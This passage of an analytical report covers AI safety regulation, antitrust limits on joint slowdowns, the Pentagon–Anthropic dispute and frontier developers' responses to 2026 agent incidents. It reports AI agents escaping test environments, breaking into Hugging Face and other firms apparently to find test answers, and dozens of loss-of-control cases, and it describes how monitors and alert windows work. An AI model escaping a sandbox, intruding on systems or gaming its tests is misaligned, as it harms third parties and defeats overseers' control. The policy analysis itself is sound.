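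Following several laws adds costs, especially for small companies. But the main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and those companies could probably use much the same documents to comply with both laws.

### Federal pressure on the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. By then Colorado had replaced its AI law, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court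 ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center denies that the president or the FTC can override state law, and said Colorado's new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Utah offers a clearer case of federal officials discouraging safety rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate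 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

### Agreements that antitrust law might forbid

Companies that want to slow down together face a different legal obstacle, the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market as unlawful in nearly all cases, without asking whether they did some good. For other agreements, judges weigh how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

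Public safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. A society of professional engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement to limit competition by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

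*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways developers could cooperate and the antitrust concerns they might raise. No court has ruled on such arrangements between AI developers, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement based on general antitrust principles.

| Cooperation | Why it might be unlawful | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
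| Testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Testers could learn a rival's commercial plans | Low if they exchange only safety results |
| Sharing incidents and alignment methods | Reports could reveal prices, costs or release dates | Low if they leave those out |
| Setting open technical standards | A standard could shut out a smaller rival | Low if anyone can take part and use it |
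| Pooling compute for safety experiments | Companies could learn one another's capacity and costs | Moderate |
| Pausing development together at a danger threshold | It limits output | High |
| Dividing products or customers among themselves | It divides the market | Very high |

Antitrust law almost always lets a company pause on its own. Several companies can also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down, because American law protects joint lobbying, and they can obey such a law once it exists. But they can't safely promise each other the same delay in private. In Gan's race model, joint restraint did far more good than restraint by one company, so antitrust law puts the most legal risk on the measure that would help most.

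Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies even from legal cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what they would allow. That December, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their joint guidelines on how competitors could work together.

Felstead proposes new legislation and official guidance, both based on existing tools. Congress has limited damages for companies that register joint research projects with the government, and in 2015 it protected companies from antitrust liability when they shared information about cyberattacks. Congress could do the same for AI safety. The Justice Department could act faster by reviewing a proposed agreement and stating in a letter whether it intended to sue, though the letter would not stop customers or rivals from suing.

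Antitrust law gives companies a good reason not to slow down together, but it doesn't explain a small alignment budget, because no rule stops a company from spending more on its own research.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has also penalized a company for restricting how customers use its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In talks about wider use of Claude, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its conditions in February 2026, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March.

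The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In August a federal court in California struck one down, finding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

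Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the Washington court's reasoning. The government had argued that Anthropic could manipulate the software. It dropped its claim that the company could do so after installation, but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited Claude's reported refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases. Every developer trains its own models and can update them, and most train them to refuse some requests, so the government could use much of this reasoning against other companies.

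On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it argued that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers so far that it could reach any government contractor. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of another outlet's article, quotes him objecting to limits on weapons development and battlefield management, which are broader than the two uses Anthropic names.

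The lost contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The designation matters more because it bars other military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure. It could afford the penalty, since it still completed the largest share sale on record two months after losing in Washington, but a smaller company might have given in.

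The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military may do with Claude, so it doesn't show that the government punished alignment research. It may still make companies less candid about risk. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank allied with Trump cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier models when it urged the court not to rehear the case. Lawyers at other companies will probably notice that an opponent can quote such warnings in court.

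### Competition with China

The administration's main strategic argument against strict rules is that they would let China catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has used this argument to support lighter regulation. If Chinese developers are close behind and less careful than American ones, an American delay could leave them with the most capable system.

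How much this counts against a rule depends on the size of the lead over China. If a law made developers wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, the first wait would erase a two-month lead but only about a third of a nine-month lead. Repeating the wait for each generation could erase the longer lead by the third, unless China's developers also slowed down.

Amodei accepts the concern about China but draws a different conclusion. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. American companies would then have a longer lead and could be more careful. In the two-team race model described earlier, a longer lead allows the leader to choose a higher level of safety but doesn't force it to. American companies would also still be racing one another.

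The administration's chip policy did not fit well with its argument about keeping ahead of China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. If keeping ahead were the only aim, limiting chip sales would have been an obvious first step. Commercial interests probably shaped both the chip policy and the resistance to safety rules.

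### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported that month. The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

California and New York only require AI companies to publish documents. The Accord would go further in one respect, by requiring an outside auditor, but a company can abandon it without a fine. Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

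In Executive Order 14409, the administration also rejected the stronger option of requiring developers to get a license before releasing a new model, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### Proposals at the end of 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres heavily influenced their vote. Several proposals were ready for the new Congress, though none had become law by early December.

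| Proposal | Stage | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it | More incident reports; disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November | Safety frameworks, incident reports, fines, and emergency power to stop dangerous models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September; in committee | A pause on advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
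| Amodei's principles | Essay published on 30 November | Risk assessments before internal training, tests with power to block a model, and a waiting period |

Some federal proposals have moved towards letting states go further. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's new outline would override only weaker state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

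Anthropic's position shifted over several months. In June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government should be able to block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But the draft bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress gave the government very little power to do so. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

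Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised Amodei's November essay but said that this draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws and invited it to prove him wrong by backing one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his criticism. In the essay, Amodei had promised to make passing his principles into law one of his top priorities, with states largely free to go further. The bills Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence of the company's position than either essay.

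Amodei's proposal would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference fits his argument that companies need a common rule, since a company that waits alone loses time to its rivals. A legal waiting period would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not have to agree on it among themselves.

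Critics doubt the proposal would prevent the worst dangers. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that officials can't safely approve models one at a time, because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do later. A company could then continue dangerous work with official approval. Better alignment research might give officials more reliable tests, but none of the bills would require companies to pay for it.

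Even a modest bill may fail. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Supporters will need votes from Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

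## The 2026 agent incidents and the resources they moved

In the summer of 2026, frontier developers admitted that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, were breaking into computer systems without permission. They then paused training, delayed models and moved staff in the second half of the year, without waiting for Congress. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge of 2023 was based on a forecast about superintelligence, and most of the compute never reached the Superalignment team. In 2026 OpenAI was responding to an actual failure, and it changed its use of compute within weeks.

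### What happened

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and spent about two and a half days in Hugging Face's systems. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions. Its investigators believed the agents were looking for answers to their test. The agents opened five datasets connected with such tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models.

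Three other developers then disclosed their own cases, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta said its Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test by an outside security firm, and blamed a misconfiguration. On 18 September Google acknowledged that Gemini had entered three companies in May, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. None of the reported break-ins had significant consequences, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

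How a company explains an incident affects which teams get more resources. If an agent reached the internet because somebody set up a test badly, the company needs better security, and it also needs better alignment if the agent should have known not to break in. Anthropic told Congress that its cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then withdrew from that position, according to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

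### What OpenAI paused

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It had since restored limited access. The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

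On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities, so its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes two larger sacrifices. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones and collected evidence that the resulting models were aligned. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much money they had cost.

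There were further pauses in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reported that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already trained the model, and by halting the rollout it lost the sales the model might have brought in.

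### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI has published a percentage for the cost of only one of the new safeguards, monitoring. Small detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger automated reviewers, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

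OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring takes about 20% of the compute used to run the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company said it would not bill customers for it.

The figure is a share of monitored inference compute, a smaller total than the one used for the 20% pledge. If monitored inference makes up 30% of a company's compute, monitoring it takes another 6%. OpenAI has not said how much of its compute the system covers, but if it covers only 5% to 10%, monitoring uses 1% to 2%, as much as Superalignment reportedly received.

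Monitoring could also help OpenAI claim that it has kept its old pledge. In the earlier example, monitoring only 100 of the 2,700 units used in the fourth year would take up all 20 pledged units. On Altman's broad reading, all 20 would count toward the pledge, even if alignment researchers received none of them.

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the internal uses and training runs that it considered riskiest, but not every run that used tools. It later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The researchers had already identified this gap, but OpenAI funded the work to close it only after agents had broken into another company. This is the clearest evidence that a visible failure moved resources when expert warnings had not.

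### What alignment researchers gained

OpenAI treats alignment as a separate safeguard from monitoring and security. It said it was using its main alignment methods at more stages of training, improving the reward models that score a system's behaviour, and training models to be more honest about what they had done. Most of this work applies existing methods to the next product. The company also promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gave no figure.

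Alignment researchers got one advantage in the competition for processors. When OpenAI moved its suspended work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment experiments. Capability researchers had to wait longer, at least for work that needed the strictest controls.

OpenAI's demand for evidence may matter more in the long run. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and in November it referred to its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a large training run can't begin without a convincing safety case, executives who want the run have a reason to pay for alignment research. In 2023 the same executives could refuse the Superalignment team's requests without delaying any product. But OpenAI judges its own evidence, so its leaders decide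 how strict the requirement is, even when they are under pressure to launch.

### Anthropic's delay and staff moves

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. But that month Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which are useful areas to work on after a break-in but are not alignment research.

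On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, would begin in January instead of November, or later if the company's safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, the teams that build and run the models.

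These are large moves compared with the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic early in the year. They also weaken the argument that a shortage of qualified people limited safety work, since Anthropic evidently thought engineers from capability teams could do some of it. Security and monitoring probably suit such transfers best. An engineer who has built training clusters can learn to defend them fairly quickly, but few people have led a long-term alignment project. Anthropic did not say how many of the 100 would work on alignment.

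| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | More training against harmful behaviour; first place in the move to secure clusters; no figure for staff or compute | An unstated share of the dozens of staff already moved and the 100 or more to follow; changes to training data and environments |
| Monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute covered | An unstated share of the same staff; checks on whether new training methods make models harder to monitor |
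| Security | Stronger isolation of tests and training; much work suspended until it met the new standard | About 150 engineers for security, reliability and privacy; restricted clusters; more than 18,000 flaws fixed |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, losing six weeks would cut it by about half. Anthropic also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

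Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives reasons to doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date or can check when training starts. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, listing it as a risk to investors. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The article still accepts that some delay probably occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

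Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

### The pacing letter and Amodei's essays

The employees who would have to carry out a slowdown had also asked for help making one possible. After the attack on Hugging Face, 1,224 people at frontier developers published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces.

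To justify their request, the signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast to understand or control, and that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone. The letter does not mention Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that no company should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

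Amodei cited both the forecast and the attack in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that developers in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments eventually reach an international agreement that includes China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, while Trump rejected a slowdown. Some readers saw Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

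The second essay, on 30 November, contained five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of development. The last would let officials block a model that reached a given level of capability without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei also wrote that a company that complied with such a law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about liability but doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company determined to evade them.

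Anthropic's own 14-day wait could directly help its alignment researchers. During that period, which starts after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, so safety researchers can use the new model before capability researchers can. The benefit depends on how Anthropic separates exempt work from capability research, since human feedback training, for example, could count as either.

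### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. These evaluators could check claims about safety spending and safeguards that outsiders have had to take on trust.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table follows the descriptions in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

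| Organisation | Task | Kind of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Alignment and monitoring |
| METR | Carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Alignment and monitoring |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Alignment |
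| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Alignment, and debugging that may also help capabilities |

Depending on the task, these arrangements let outsiders see unfinished models as well as finished ones, along with source code, training data and monitoring systems. But outsiders have much less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This may make employees with complaints hesitate to contact Apollo, especially after OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR.

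Apollo's six assessors will work at OpenAI for four months, the equivalent of one person working for two years. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the rules for their two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can't publish what they learn from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the assessors may say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

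thezvi welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord, which asks for less. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, whose researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed help from AI was a large part of why. Outsiders could not have made that estimate from published papers or headcounts. Even so, thezvi thinks neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

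### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced its four agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and its controlling foundation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other people's systems. It also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

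According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The 80-plus incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

One allegation concerns the safeguards that OpenAI introduced after the summer. On 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If this is true, detection, the expensive part of the new system, worked, but staff took longer to respond than the half hour that OpenAI had allowed in August for serious alerts.

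According to KPBS, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling out the company for a problem all the large developers had found. He said the company had cooperated with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations and fined both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about the base salary OpenAI advertises for one safety researcher. Counting all 17,600 recovered actions separately would bring the total to $88 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court to make the company install monitoring and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order could affect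 the safety budget more than the fines, but OpenAI could obey it without spending anything more on alignment research.

### Why the companies acted

The incidents best explain OpenAI's first steps. Right after the attack, it restricted code and internet access, including the route agents had used to escape. The announcement of the wider pause and the 20% monitoring overhead came about five weeks after the attack ended. By contrast, the Superalignment team existed for ten months without receiving most of the compute it expected.

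Rising capability explains the extra controls on Astra, because OpenAI's tests of it would have triggered the framework's requirements even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI named both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for the two-week pause and the postponed training run, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is harder to explain by its incidents alone. It disclosed them in July, said in August that it did not need to slow down, and by late October had decided to delay. Amodei denied that any incident or suspected incident had caused the delay. By then OpenAI had paused some of its own training, which reduced what Anthropic stood to lose by waiting. That fits the race models described earlier, although Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

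Public pressure probably had its greatest influence on what companies disclosed and promised. Google's agents broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only after a newspaper inquiry in September. Embedded evaluators are also a visible answer to public distrust, and they cost far less than delaying a model. Meta began delaying its Muse agent in April, before any of the four companies had disclosed an incident, so the disclosures and the public reaction to them could not have started the delay.

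California's subpoena in October and lawsuit in November came after the summer's pauses, so they can't have caused them. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, and OpenAI's lawyers would have seen the risk of a lawsuit long before California sued. An attack that becomes public can raise both a company's estimate of the risk and the share of the harm it bears. Both changes have the same effect on spending in the model described earlier, so we can't tell from the increase in spending how much OpenAI feared another accident and how much it feared having to pay for one.
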